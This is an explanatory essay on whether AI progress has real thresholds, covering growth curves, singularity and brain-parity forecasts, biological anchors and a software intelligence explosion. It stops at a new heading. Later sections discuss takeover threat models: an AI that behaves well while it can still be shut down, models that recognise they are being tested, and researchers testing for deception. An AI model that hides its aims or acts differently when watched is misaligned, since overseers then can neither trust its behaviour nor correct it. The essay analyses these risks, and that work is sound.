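# Why AI risk thinking keeps returning to thresholds when AI progress looks gradual

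## What a threshold is, and how a curve can lack one

In debates about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), a threshold is a point on a scale where someone claims that something changes in kind, or where a rule takes effect. The best-known example is the singularity, a supposed point after which AI-driven change becomes too fast or too strange to predict. Another is brain parity, when a computer matches the estimated processing power of a human brain. A third is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary widely. Companies and governments also write thresholds into their rules, which impose extra duties when a model exceeds a set level of ability or its training used more than a set amount of computation.

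Most measurements of AI progress show fairly steady, uneven curves with an occasional change of slope, rather than thresholds. Either people have invented thresholds that don't exist, or the curves leave out something real. Which is true depends largely on the kind of threshold a person has in mind.

### Four meanings of the word

A flooding river illustrates the four meanings of "threshold" that matter here. If a dam upstream bursts, the water level jumps, and only this kind of threshold leaves a break in the record of water levels. If the level rises gradually instead, the town behind the levee stays dry until the water reaches the top, then floods within the hour. Some time before that, the last road out goes under, and anyone still in town has to stay. A painted mark on the gauge by the bridge shows the level at which the council has promised to order an evacuation.

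For AI, the burst dam corresponds to a jump in ability, when one system does far better than the best system before it. The flooded streets correspond to a jump in effects, say on jobs or economic output. Either jump can happen without the other. *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay, argues that even a system past some agreed line of ability would change the economy over decades, because firms must first develop products, train staff and reorganise. The forum post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* describes the opposite case, in which AI improves gradually but has no major effect on the economy until it is close to transforming it.

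One kind of threshold is a point of no return. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo defines it as the day on which people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. That day could come years before any AI holds political power. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, a developer has an unreleased superhuman system that nobody knows how to align with its makers' intentions, and rivals will soon deploy their own. In another, weak and narrow AIs earn so much money that political opposition blocks any slowdown. In a third, persuasion tools have damaged public debate so badly that no government will take the risk seriously, although AI is not yet very capable at anything else. The last two examples involve no leap in general ability. Kokotajlo also concedes that influence might drain away over several years, with no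 single day on which it is lost. *AGI is not a milestone* rejects the idea of a critical point for human control, arguing that ability is a property of an AI system, whereas power depends on what people allow the system to do.

Some thresholds are lines drawn for a rule. Legislators set a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour because they need a number that drivers and police can check, even though the physics of collisions does not change suddenly at 50. A legal threshold is therefore not evidence of a natural one, and a law can sensibly set a threshold on a smooth curve.

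### Measuring a jump

We can say that ability jumped only if we have some idea of how far it would have risen anyway. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above the level expected from past progress. Its size is the number of years of progress at the past rate that would have produced the same improvement.

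AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives a worked example. Five years ago the record on some measure was 600 units, and it had been rising by two units a year, so the trend points to 610 today. A new machine reaches 800. At the old rate, that gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

AI Impacts counts jumps of ten years or more as substantial and jumps of a hundred or more as large. It keeps the word "robust", as AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) explains, for cases where the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly departs from it. A jump in computer chess in 2007 was worth a little over five years, too little to make the list. (What the group found when it applied this yardstick to the history of technology belongs with the case for gradual change.)

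Under this definition, a spectacular advance may count as only a year or two of progress if the trend is already climbing fast. A sudden return to the old trend after a century of stagnation scores zero, because AI Impacts subtracts the years that passed. The first scooter of a new brand takes the number of such scooters from zero to one, which counts as infinitely many years of progress, but the group sets such cases aside as common and uninteresting. If two surprising advances come in a row, it usually concludes that a faster trend has begun and measures later points against that trend. A lasting acceleration therefore counts as a jump or two, and then as normal progress.

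### Smooth does not mean slow

Mathematicians use "discontinuous" more strictly, for a function with a gap in it. The standard example is the step function, which equals 0 up to some moment and 1 afterwards, with no values in between. *Continuity Assumptions*, a forum post about disagreements in AI safety, compares the step with a very steep but smooth slope, which looks the same from a distance.

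The curve x = 1/(1 + e^(−st)) climbs smoothly from near 0 to near 1, and s sets its steepness. Going from 10 percent of the way up to 90 percent takes about 4.4/s units of time. If time is measured in years, that is about 4.4 years when s is 1 and about sixteen days when s is 100. With a large enough s, the climb takes only an afternoon, but the curve still passes through every value in between.

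Safety researchers care whether a curve has those values in between. According to *Continuity Assumptions*, if progress is continuous, AI that deceives people badly will appear before AI that deceives them expertly. Developers who test a model for deception throughout training would see the clumsy attempts and could stop training. If the ability arrives in a true step, they would have no clumsy attempts to see, and methods that worked on weaker systems may fail on stronger ones.

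One commenter on the post objected that if a new training method took a model from the level of a preschooler to superintelligence in 24 hours, the change would be smooth, but nobody would have time to learn from the intermediate stages. The post's author replied that a developer with fast enough oversight could still halt the training. Another commenter put the dividing line where a change happens faster than people can notice it, decide what to do and act. That test seems more useful because it makes the importance of continuity depend on how quickly people can respond as well as on the shape of the curve.

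How sharp a jump looks also depends on the horizontal axis. The skill of the Go-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero seems to jump when plotted against calendar time, but *Continuity Assumptions* notes that the jump is much less pronounced when the axis shows learning effort.

The word "slow" can also mislead. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability, however long it takes. According to AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if months or years, and slow if decades or centuries. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano instead proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, several times the usual pace of the world economy. A takeoff that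 is slow in Christiano's sense could still drastically change most people's lives within a decade.

### Three growth curves

Whether a smooth curve has a special moment depends on how its growth relates to its size. Each of the three curves below starts at 1 and initially rises by 0.1 a year.

| Year (t) | Straight line: 1 + 0.1t | Exponential: e^(0.1t) | Hyperbola: 1/(1 − 0.1t) |
|---|---|---|---|
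| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 1.90 | 2.46 | 10.0 |
| 9.9 | 1.99 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.72 | no value |

After a year the columns differ by about one percent, so it may be hard to tell from a short record which curve AI is on.

The straight line rises by the same amount every year. The years differ only in the total so far, so no point on the line is a threshold.

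An exponential grows in proportion to its size, so it always takes the same time to double. The position of its "knee", the point where it seems to turn sharply upward, depends on where the chart ends. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year. On a ten-year chart it ends at 1,024, and the knee appears around year 7, when the curve has reached an eighth of the chart's height. On a twenty-year chart it ends above a million, the curve still looks flat at year 7, and the knee appears around year 17, again three doublings before the end. On a logarithmic axis, where equal steps upward stand for equal multiplications, the exponential is a straight line with no knee.

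Since 2^(t+s) = 2^s × 2^t, moving along the curve by s years only multiplies everything by a constant. In any year, the level ten years ahead is 1,024 times the present one, and the level ten years back is 1/1,024 of it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described technological progress this way in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*: "it always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". The feeling that progress is about to turn vertical is therefore not evidence of a threshold. Yet the essay begins by placing humanity "past the event horizon", the boundary of a black hole, though an exponential has no such boundary. *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) reports that he said on a podcast in July 2026 that we are now in the singularity.

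Anyone can pick a level on an exponential and work out when the curve will cross it, but the date depends on the level they picked. The quantity that doubles yearly passes 1,000 just before year 10. Doubling the level to 2,000 delays the crossing by a year.

Of the three curves, only the hyperbola has a date built into it. In its general form, x = 1/(c − kt), the denominator shrinks steadily to zero at t = c/k, and x grows without limit as t approaches that date. In the table, c is 1 and k is 0.1, so the date is year 10. Whenever the time left halves, x doubles, so the doublings take five years, then two and a half, then one and a quarter, and infinitely many of them fit in before year 10. Changing the units or using a logarithmic axis doesn't move the date. There is a finite date because this hyperbola grows in proportion to x², whereas an exponential grows in proportion to x. Any fixed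 power above the first has the same effect.

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted such a curve to the human population. Crowding slows the growth of most animal populations, but the paper's hypothesis was that human populations might grow faster per head as they get larger, because people can communicate and cooperate. The curve closely fitted 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, with a typical error of about 7 percent. It reached infinity late in 2026, give or take five and a half years. The paper's full title gives the date as Friday, 13 November, which was von Foerster's birthday, according to the biologist Joel Cohen in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026). Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that population on this curve would double in about 30 years from 1960,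 in five years by 2016 and in six months by the end of 2025.

When the day came, a little over 8 billion people were alive and many governments were worried about low birth rates. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula had stayed relatively accurate until about 1993. In Cohen's view, it left out the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children. The physicist Victor Yakovenko has since repeated the exercise with data up to 2023 in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*. He found a hyperbolic stretch beginning around 1700 that, if extended, would reach infinity in 2030. Since no population can be infinite, the formula must fail by that date at the latest. Growth may depart from the formula decades earlier, and the date gives no reason to expect anything else to happen then.

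Whether something counts as a jump also depends on the curve one expects progress to follow. AI Impacts estimates that the *Great Eastern*, a giant nineteenth-century steamship, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. It was 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, depending on the measure of size.

A hyperbola is continuous until the date at which it becomes infinite, so a process can approach a singularity without any discontinuity. AI Impacts makes a similar point about an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid growth in AI ability caused by AI improving AI. Each step would be only a little faster than the last, so the growth would not strictly be discontinuous, though it could look much like a discontinuity to people living through it. Feedback alone does not guarantee growth this fast. Savings at compound interest, for example, grow only exponentially. Hyperbolic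 growth requires the percentage growth rate itself to keep rising as the level rises.

### Three positions on AI

Some people think AI will cross a real threshold when it can take over the work of improving AI, or when people can no longer correct it. They expect the world to work differently after that, so earlier trends would be a poor guide.

Others think there is no such point. In their view, AI's abilities improve gradually, the effects spread as fast as people and institutions change, and "AGI" doesn't mark a moment when anything in particular happens.

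A third group accepts that the curves are steady but still expects sudden consequences. An AI that improves smoothly can pass the point where it becomes cheaper than a worker or good enough to get past a defence, and a lot may then change quickly.

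## Forecasts built on a date: the singularity and brain parity

People who expect AI to cross a real threshold have often predicted the year it will happen. Most of these forecasts base the year on an estimate of when computers will match the brain, and the threshold's importance on an argument about what very intelligent machines would do.

### From the last invention to the singularity

The argument comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people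 would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but his argument doesn't depend on the date. It also doesn't require a machine that meets his whole definition. An explosion could in principle start with a system that is good at designing machines but poor at much else, because only design skill feeds back into the design of machines. Good also guessed that the machine would have to be "ultraparallel", performing huge numbers of calculations at once, as today's AI chips do.

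In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He named exact years because a critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. He based this range largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. AI was one of four routes he described to such intelligence, along with computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological enhancement of the brain.

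Vinge expected a sharp break. He argued that animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, whereas people can try out possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that could do this much faster still would leave people as far behind as people have left animals, and would create even more intelligent minds in less and less time. He called the event a singularity because existing ways of predicting the future would stop working. He thought it might surprise even the researchers responsible, and imagined them protesting that all their previous models had been "catatonic" and that they had only been adjusting some parameters.

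Vinge expected self-aware machines only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than a brain, because writing the software would involve many false starts. He explained that the forecast could fail if single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed. The computers of 1992 might then be too weak by a factor of about ten billion, and hardware progress might level off before closing the gap. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, he presented the singularity as one scenario among several.

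In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge conversing by text cannot tell the machine from a person. He set the singularity at 2045. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) kept both dates. Kurzweil arrived at 2045 by extending the exponential growth of computing power per dollar to the point where the machine intelligence created in a single year would be about a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005. A different multiple would have given a different date.

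At a talk in about 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked Kurzweil why computing power would keep growing at its old pace once machines as able as people were designing chips and thinking thousands of times faster. As Yudkowsky recalls in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Kurzweil replied that the machines' faster research was what would keep the trend going. Kurzweil's singularity is therefore a point on an unbroken curve, unlike Vinge's, which marks where the old curves stop being useful.

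### Brain parity, step by step

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec worked out the best-known estimate of brain parity. He started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it well and robot-vision programs already did a similar job.

The retina checks about a million patches of an image for edges and movement, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions to check one patch once, so matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Scaling up by that factor gives 10^9 × 10^5 = 10^14, or 100 trillion, instructions a second for the brain.

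The last step is the weakest, because it assumes that each cubic millimetre of brain does as much useful computing as a cubic millimetre of retina. Moravec gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion. Scaling by neurons therefore multiplies the retina's figure by only 1,000 and puts the brain at 10^12, a hundredth of the estimate based on volume. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalled an earlier estimate of 10^13, which he had scaled by neuron count.

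Moravec used chess to check his brain estimate. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. A general-purpose computer would have needed about 3 trillion instructions a second to do the same, a thirtieth of the brain estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. He had no independent measurement of that fraction, so the check adds little support for his estimate.

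Moravec expected the biggest supercomputers to have more than this much computing power within a decade, but he doubted that anyone would use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to do what a person could do. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense when their "brains" cost about $1,000. Extending the trend in prices, he forecast that home computers would reach 100 trillion instructions a second before 2030.

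Moravec emphasised hardware because he concluded from the history of AI research that a shortage of computing power had held the field back. Between 1960 and 1990, the computers available to a typical AI program stayed at about a million instructions a second, roughly the power of an insect's nervous system by his conversion. Computers improved enormously over that period, but AI laboratories had less money for each machine and bought cheaper ones. After 1990, the power available to each program doubled yearly, and machines began to read text, recognise speech and drive across the country.

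Yet Moravec described a gradual rise rather than a single moment of arrival, comparing computers' growing ability to water slowly flooding a landscape. Arithmetic and rote memory lay in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He expected the water to cover the peaks within about fifty years. In *Rise of the Robots*, he expected machines to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, about two decades after his date for cheap hardware.

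### When the hardware caught up

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith revisited the estimate. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts. He measured computing in floating-point operations, single additions or multiplications of numbers with a movable decimal point.

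The method Carlsmith trusted most starts from the signals that cross the junctions between neurons. The brain has somewhere between 10^13 and 10^15 of these every second, and imitating the effect of each might take 1 to 100 operations, which gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough to match the brain's performance, and less than 10 percent likely that it would take more than 10^21. He gave less weight to estimates scaled up from the retina, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain.

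These are estimates of what would be enough with the right software. Methods better than the brain's might need far less, and Carlsmith warned that the right software might be very hard to create.

The fastest supercomputers passed through the whole range from 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second between the early 2000s and 2018. IBM's Roadrunner was the first to sustain 10^15, in 2008. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, reaches about the same speed at its peak, using the low-precision arithmetic common in AI. The B200, which Nvidia announced in 2024, is roughly twice as fast, so a single chip now exceeds Carlsmith's central guess for the brain. The RTX 4090, a 2022 gaming card that cost about $1,600, nearly reaches Moravec's lower figure, at some 80 trillion operations a second.

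None of these crossings produced a visible event. ChatGPT appeared within weeks of the H100, but OpenAI had finished training the underlying model in early 2022, before the chip went on sale. Real programs also rarely reach a chip's peak speed, and, as Carlsmith noted, a machine that matched the brain would need enough memory and fast enough access to it. Accounting for these limits could move the date of parity by some years, but the new date wouldn't coincide with any particular event either.

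### From running a mind to training one

Training a system can take far more computation than running it. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition program. It uses about 10^10 operations to classify a picture, but training it took about 10^19, a billion times as many. Moravec had partly anticipated this. He expected big computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, to do the learning and then copy the results into each robot.

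In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, forecast when somebody could afford to train a transformative AI, meaning one that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The forecast became known as "biological anchors".

The model compares the computation that such training would need with the computation available. Nobody knew how much it would need, so Cotra took several guesses from biology, called "anchors", and weighted them by how plausible they seemed. The lowest anchor was the computation a person's brain performs as they grow up. At 10^15 operations a second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, that comes to 10^24 operations. The highest was all the computation done by animal nervous systems over evolution, more than 10^40 operations. Estimates for training a network about as powerful as the brain fell between these two, and varied with whether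 the AI had to plan over seconds, weeks or years.

Available computation grows as companies spend more and chips get cheaper. Better algorithms also help by achieving the same result with fewer operations. Forecasters multiply the available operations by this efficiency gain to get what they call effective compute. The forecast date is the year effective compute reaches the requirement.

The requirement was so uncertain that Cotra spread the probability of crossing it over many decades. The blogger Scott Alexander reported her result in *Biological Anchors* (2022) as a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. Like hardware parity, one of the anchors has since been passed without transformative AI arriving. Cotra had given little weight to this anchor, the 10^24 operations of a human upbringing. By common estimates, training GPT-4, which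 OpenAI released in 2023, took about twenty times as many.

### Yudkowsky's objection and how the model fared

Yudkowsky thought the whole approach was a mistake. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he argued that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they would need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot only the first on a graph, and not knowing either of the other two is enough to spoil the prediction. Yudkowsky accepted that the rising supply of computing power would someday meet the falling requirement, but he denied that anyone could use biology to predict when.

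Yudkowsky supported this by comparing computation with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy too differently. He argued that they use computation just as differently, and that people find the comparison of computation more convincing only because they know less about it. Counting the computation in evolution instead of in a single brain would repeat Moravec's error.

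The 20-watt comparison is an effective argument against treating brain parity as a trigger. It is less convincing against Cotra, because computation has predicted AI progress far better than wattage has. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander judges that most of her assumptions have held up. AI has improved since 2020 largely through giant data centres, and gains from better methods have been measurable as multiples of computing power. But he thinks a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible.

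Much of Alexander's diagnosis draws on a 2025 report card by John Crox, which compared the assumptions of a 2023 model by Tom Davidson with data from the research group Epoch AI. Davidson's model, a successor to Cotra's, allowed for AI speeding up AI research and gave a median of 2043. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold a year. Their estimates of spending and chip prices were close. Most of the error came from algorithmic efficiency, which about tripled each year, while the models had assumed annual gains of about 30 percent.

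Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because nobody could yet optimise for it directly. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made most of the simple gains. Cotra said she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

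A small error in an annual growth rate compounds over decades. If effective compute has to grow by twelve orders of magnitude, the figure Alexander mentions, that takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and less than 12 at 10.7-fold. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, the forecast moved to 2030.

Who won the argument is harder to settle. Yudkowsky had predicted that two years before the end of the world, another biological estimate would put AGI 30 years away. The corrected model no longer puts it that far off. But Yudkowsky had also expected AGI sooner than Cotra did, either because existing methods would succeed quickly or because researchers would find better ones, and Alexander gives him credit for this. Alexander sees no sign of the new paradigm that Yudkowsky thought might make the calculation irrelevant. He notes a bend in one trend around 2024, when developers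 began letting models use more computation on each answer. Cotra's model measured training, so it didn't account for that change. Alexander considers the effect too small to explain the error, which seems right given how much of the error the algorithms account for.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find that AGI forecasts from models based on computing power now centre on the 2030s. They warn that the field has no resolved AGI forecasts to test its methods against. They advise using the forecasts to build scenarios rather than planning around a single date.

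### The gentle version

While forecasters were moving their dates closer, Altman argued in *The Gentle Singularity* that the takeoff had already started and felt much less strange than people had expected. In his account, people are amazed by each new ability, then get used to it and soon demand more. He describes researchers' use of AI to speed up their own work as a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". He also gives dates: AI agents doing real cognitive work in 2025, systems that produce new insights probably in 2026, and robots doing tasks in the physical world perhaps in 2027. He expects ordinary life to continue in the 2030s, with people still loving their families and swimming in lakes.

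Altman's description keeps Vinge's term but drops the sudden break that made the singularity a threshold, so saying that we are in the singularity adds little to saying that progress is fast. Altman runs a company that sells AI, so he has an interest in the change seeming manageable. His description could still be true, and it fits experience since 2020 better than Vinge's "blink of an eye" does.

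### Good timing, wrong shape

The hardware forecasts were very good. The supercomputers and cheap machines Moravec predicted both arrived roughly on schedule. The end of Vinge's window and Kurzweil's date of 2029 are still ahead, and both are close to the dates that many forecasters now favour. Cotra's much more careful model gave a later date than either.

Exponential growth explains part of this success. If computing power per dollar doubles every year, an estimate of the brain that is wrong by a factor of 1,000 moves the date of parity by only ten years. Carlsmith's entire range, a factor of 10,000, covers about 13 years. Even a crude estimate could therefore give a decent date for the hardware. Selection may explain some of the rest, because people remember the forecasts that look good in hindsight. Good's deadline passed without an ultraintelligent machine. Yudkowsky's forecast also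 failed. As a teenager in 1999, he called 2020 the most realistic date for an AI that would improve itself beyond human level.

The transition has looked different from what Good and Vinge described. Good's machine surpasses people at everything, but real systems overtook people at one task after another. Vinge imagined that the models before the breakthrough would seem catatonic, but millions of people used the models that came before today's best. Moravec's rising flood fits best, though he got the order partly wrong. Machines could converse fluently, a skill near his peak of social interaction, well before they could tidy a kitchen.

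Parity passed quietly because AI had been gaining ability all along as computing power grew, which these early forecasts largely missed. Vinge, in particular, pictured the hardware being ready before anybody had written the right program. In modern AI, as Carlsmith points out, training turns computation and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to make, so extra computing power brought extra ability without anybody having to work out the program first.

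Even so, the smooth climb doesn't refute Vinge. He expected automation to take over higher and higher levels of work, and the idea of a singularity to become commonplace, before the event came as a surprise. He and Good placed the break at the point where machines take over making better machines, and a computer can match the brain's speed long before it can do that.

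## The case for real thresholds: self-improving research and the point of no return

The feedback that Good and Vinge described can happen without a sudden leap in ability, as long as each improvement in AI brings the next one sooner.

### When research speeds itself up

The most carefully worked-out version of the argument is about software. New chip factories take years to build, but a better algorithm can run on existing chips straight away. Suppose a company's stock of chips stays fixed and AI does all of its research. Only software efficiency improves, meaning how much useful AI work the company gets out of each chip.

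Improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Researchers measure how quickly this happens with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort (all the work done on the problem so far) doubles once.

If r is 2, doubling efficiency requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of √2, or 1.41, so each doubling takes 1.41 times as much new work as the one before. But AI does the work, and doubling its efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so the next doubling takes 0.71 times as long. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 2.69 times as much work as the last. The workforce still only doubles, so the next doubling takes 1.35 times as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

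The table starts from a first doubling of 12 months.

| Doubling of software efficiency | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 16.2 months | 12 months | 8.5 months |
| Third | 21.7 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Fifth | 39.4 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| First ten together | 53 years | 10 years | 40 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. When r is 2, each doubling takes so much less time than the last that infinitely many would fit into about 41 months, much as they did on the hyperbola. Software can't become infinitely efficient, so r has to fall eventually, but an explosion only requires r to stay above 1 for long enough to matter.

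At r = 1, every doubling takes the same time, and growth is exponential. This value is a real threshold on a smooth curve, because successive doublings get shorter above it and longer below it. The difference would be hard to see at first. The second doubling takes 11.3 months if r is 1.1 and 13 months if r is 0.9.

Because r describes how quickly good ideas run out, AI doesn't cross this line by becoming more capable. It can cross a different threshold by becoming able to do the research. If r is above 1 at that point, progress keeps accelerating. If r is below 1, progress may still speed up a lot when the AI researchers arrive, but then slows down again.

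### How large is r?

Researchers at Epoch AI estimated r in 2024 from the history of several kinds of software. They put it at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and above 1 for some other software, including image recognition, though the estimates above 1 had wide margins of error. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reviewed this evidence in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and leaned towards a value above 1. Later that year Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

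That range covers very different futures. If the first doubling again takes 12 months and r is 0.4, each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the last. If r stayed at 1.2, the whole infinite series of doublings would take about nine years, and at 3.6 it would take about 30 months. Davidson and Houlden estimated about a 60 percent chance that a software explosion would squeeze more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would squeeze in more than ten.

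Better data may not narrow the range much. AI developers have added researchers and chips at the same time, so it is hard to separate what each contributed. The estimates also come from research done by people, at levels of efficiency that AI systems doing the research would soon exceed.

A related argument doesn't depend on r being above 1. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, notes that the world's research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. It estimates that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of people, or roughly 25-fold a year.

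Suppose people supply 1,000 units of research effort, growing by 5 percent a year, while AI supplies one unit, growing 25-fold a year. The total rises by 7 percent in the first year, by 61 percent in the second and almost tenfold in the third. Each part grows at a constant rate, but the total accelerates sharply as AI's contribution catches up with people's. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, with mathematics speeding up more than drug development, which depends on slow experiments.

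The weak point is measuring human and AI work in a common unit. A thousand AI systems that write excellent code but can't tell which ideas are promising aren't equivalent to a research team, so the crossover could come much later than counting their work would suggest.

### Would a shortage of chips stop it?

The main objection to a software explosion is that AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, because they do so by training models. If a company has a million AI researchers and the same chips as before, most of them may have to wait to run their experiments.

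Economists describe such cases with a formula for two inputs that can only partly replace each other. If K is the computing power available for experiments and L is research labour, both set at 1 today, and both matter equally at the start, research output is (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If computing power stays fixed, even unlimited labour only doubles output when ρ is −1. The ceiling is 4 times today's output when ρ is −0.5, and 32 times when it is −0.2. At ρ = 0 there is no ceiling, though each doubling of labour raises output by only 41 percent.

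A low ceiling would stop the feedback whatever the value of r, because extra AI researchers would soon contribute almost nothing. Even without a ceiling, scarce chips make an explosion harder. If ρ is 0 and the computing power available for experiments stays fixed, an explosion requires r to be above 2 rather than above 1.

Davidson replies that economists mostly estimated ρ from industries such as manufacturing, where firms combine workers and machines in established ways. He argues that a vast number of fast researchers might find ways of working that need fewer chips, such as running smaller experiments, choosing them more carefully and stopping failures earlier. He also argues that with more efficient algorithms, each experiment would need less computation, so the same chips could run more of them. In that case better software increases both inputs, and the threshold for r falls back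 towards 1.

The last reply fails if the experiments that matter must use models close in size to the largest current ones. The computing power those experiments need doesn't fall, because developers keep making the largest models larger. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to settle the matter in 2025 with data from four AI developers. They found that labour could easily replace computing power when they measured it in the ordinary way, but hardly at all when they measured it relative to the size of the largest models. The right measure depends on how much researchers can learn from small models, and they disagree about that.

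### The first critical try

The point of no return would be a threshold even without runaway self-improvement in AI research. The argument for it requires only that somebody eventually builds an AI that could take control from people if it tried.

Yudkowsky has long argued that researchers must get such an AI right on the "first critical try". In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, divide the future into the time before AI could defeat humanity and the time after. Researchers can run as many experiments as they like before that point and recover from their mistakes. But their methods then have to work on an AI they have never been able to test when it had that power, and a serious failure would leave nobody to fix it. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test for years on the ground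 but can't go and repair once it has left.

The argument assumes that some AI will be able to take over. This could happen even if progress is smooth, because a small gain in ability can decide whether an attempt succeeds. Better computer security would raise the level of ability needed to take over, and careless use of AI would lower it, which is partly why *AGI is not a milestone* treats power separately from ability. Control could also pass gradually to many AIs, none of which could have seized it alone.

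Like Kokotajlo, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) accepts in *Quickly, There's No Time* that there may be no single decisive moment. He still thinks it useful to speak of a point of no return, and for planning it probably is. But a blurred line weakens the word "first", because an AI that is almost strong enough might try and fail, and people could then learn from the attempt.

The argument also assumes that tests on weaker AI can't settle what a stronger one will do. The best reason to believe this is that an AI with aims of its own would have grounds to behave well while people can still shut it down, so its behaviour would look the same as that of an AI that shares its developers' aims. Even realistic tests can fail if a model recognises them as tests, and in 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic reported models remarking that they seemed to be in a test.

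In 2022, Christiano replied that Yudkowsky was conflating two claims. Christiano agreed that people must succeed on the first critical try, but not that they can learn little from experiments before it. Researchers can deliberately train a model to deceive and check whether their methods detect it. They can also test a model in a setting that falsely appears unmonitored. If progress is continuous, the last AI they test this way will be only slightly weaker than the first one that could take over.

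I think Christiano's argument is the stronger one as long as progress is slow enough for people to do the tests. A software explosion would be too fast for that. If a company went through several generations of AI in a month, the last one people had studied properly might be far weaker than the one in charge of its data centres. So the two arguments for a threshold support each other, and how seriously to take the second depends partly on r.

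It's possible to succeed with only one try. Apollo 11 landed on the Moon at the first attempt, though its engineers understood the physics well and earlier crews had rehearsed nearly every other stage. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI is a much worse case, because developers grow modern AI through training and don't understand in detail what results. The one-try argument gives good grounds for believing in a threshold, but most of the pessimism comes from the further claim that people poorly understand what they are building.

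### Is the loop closing?
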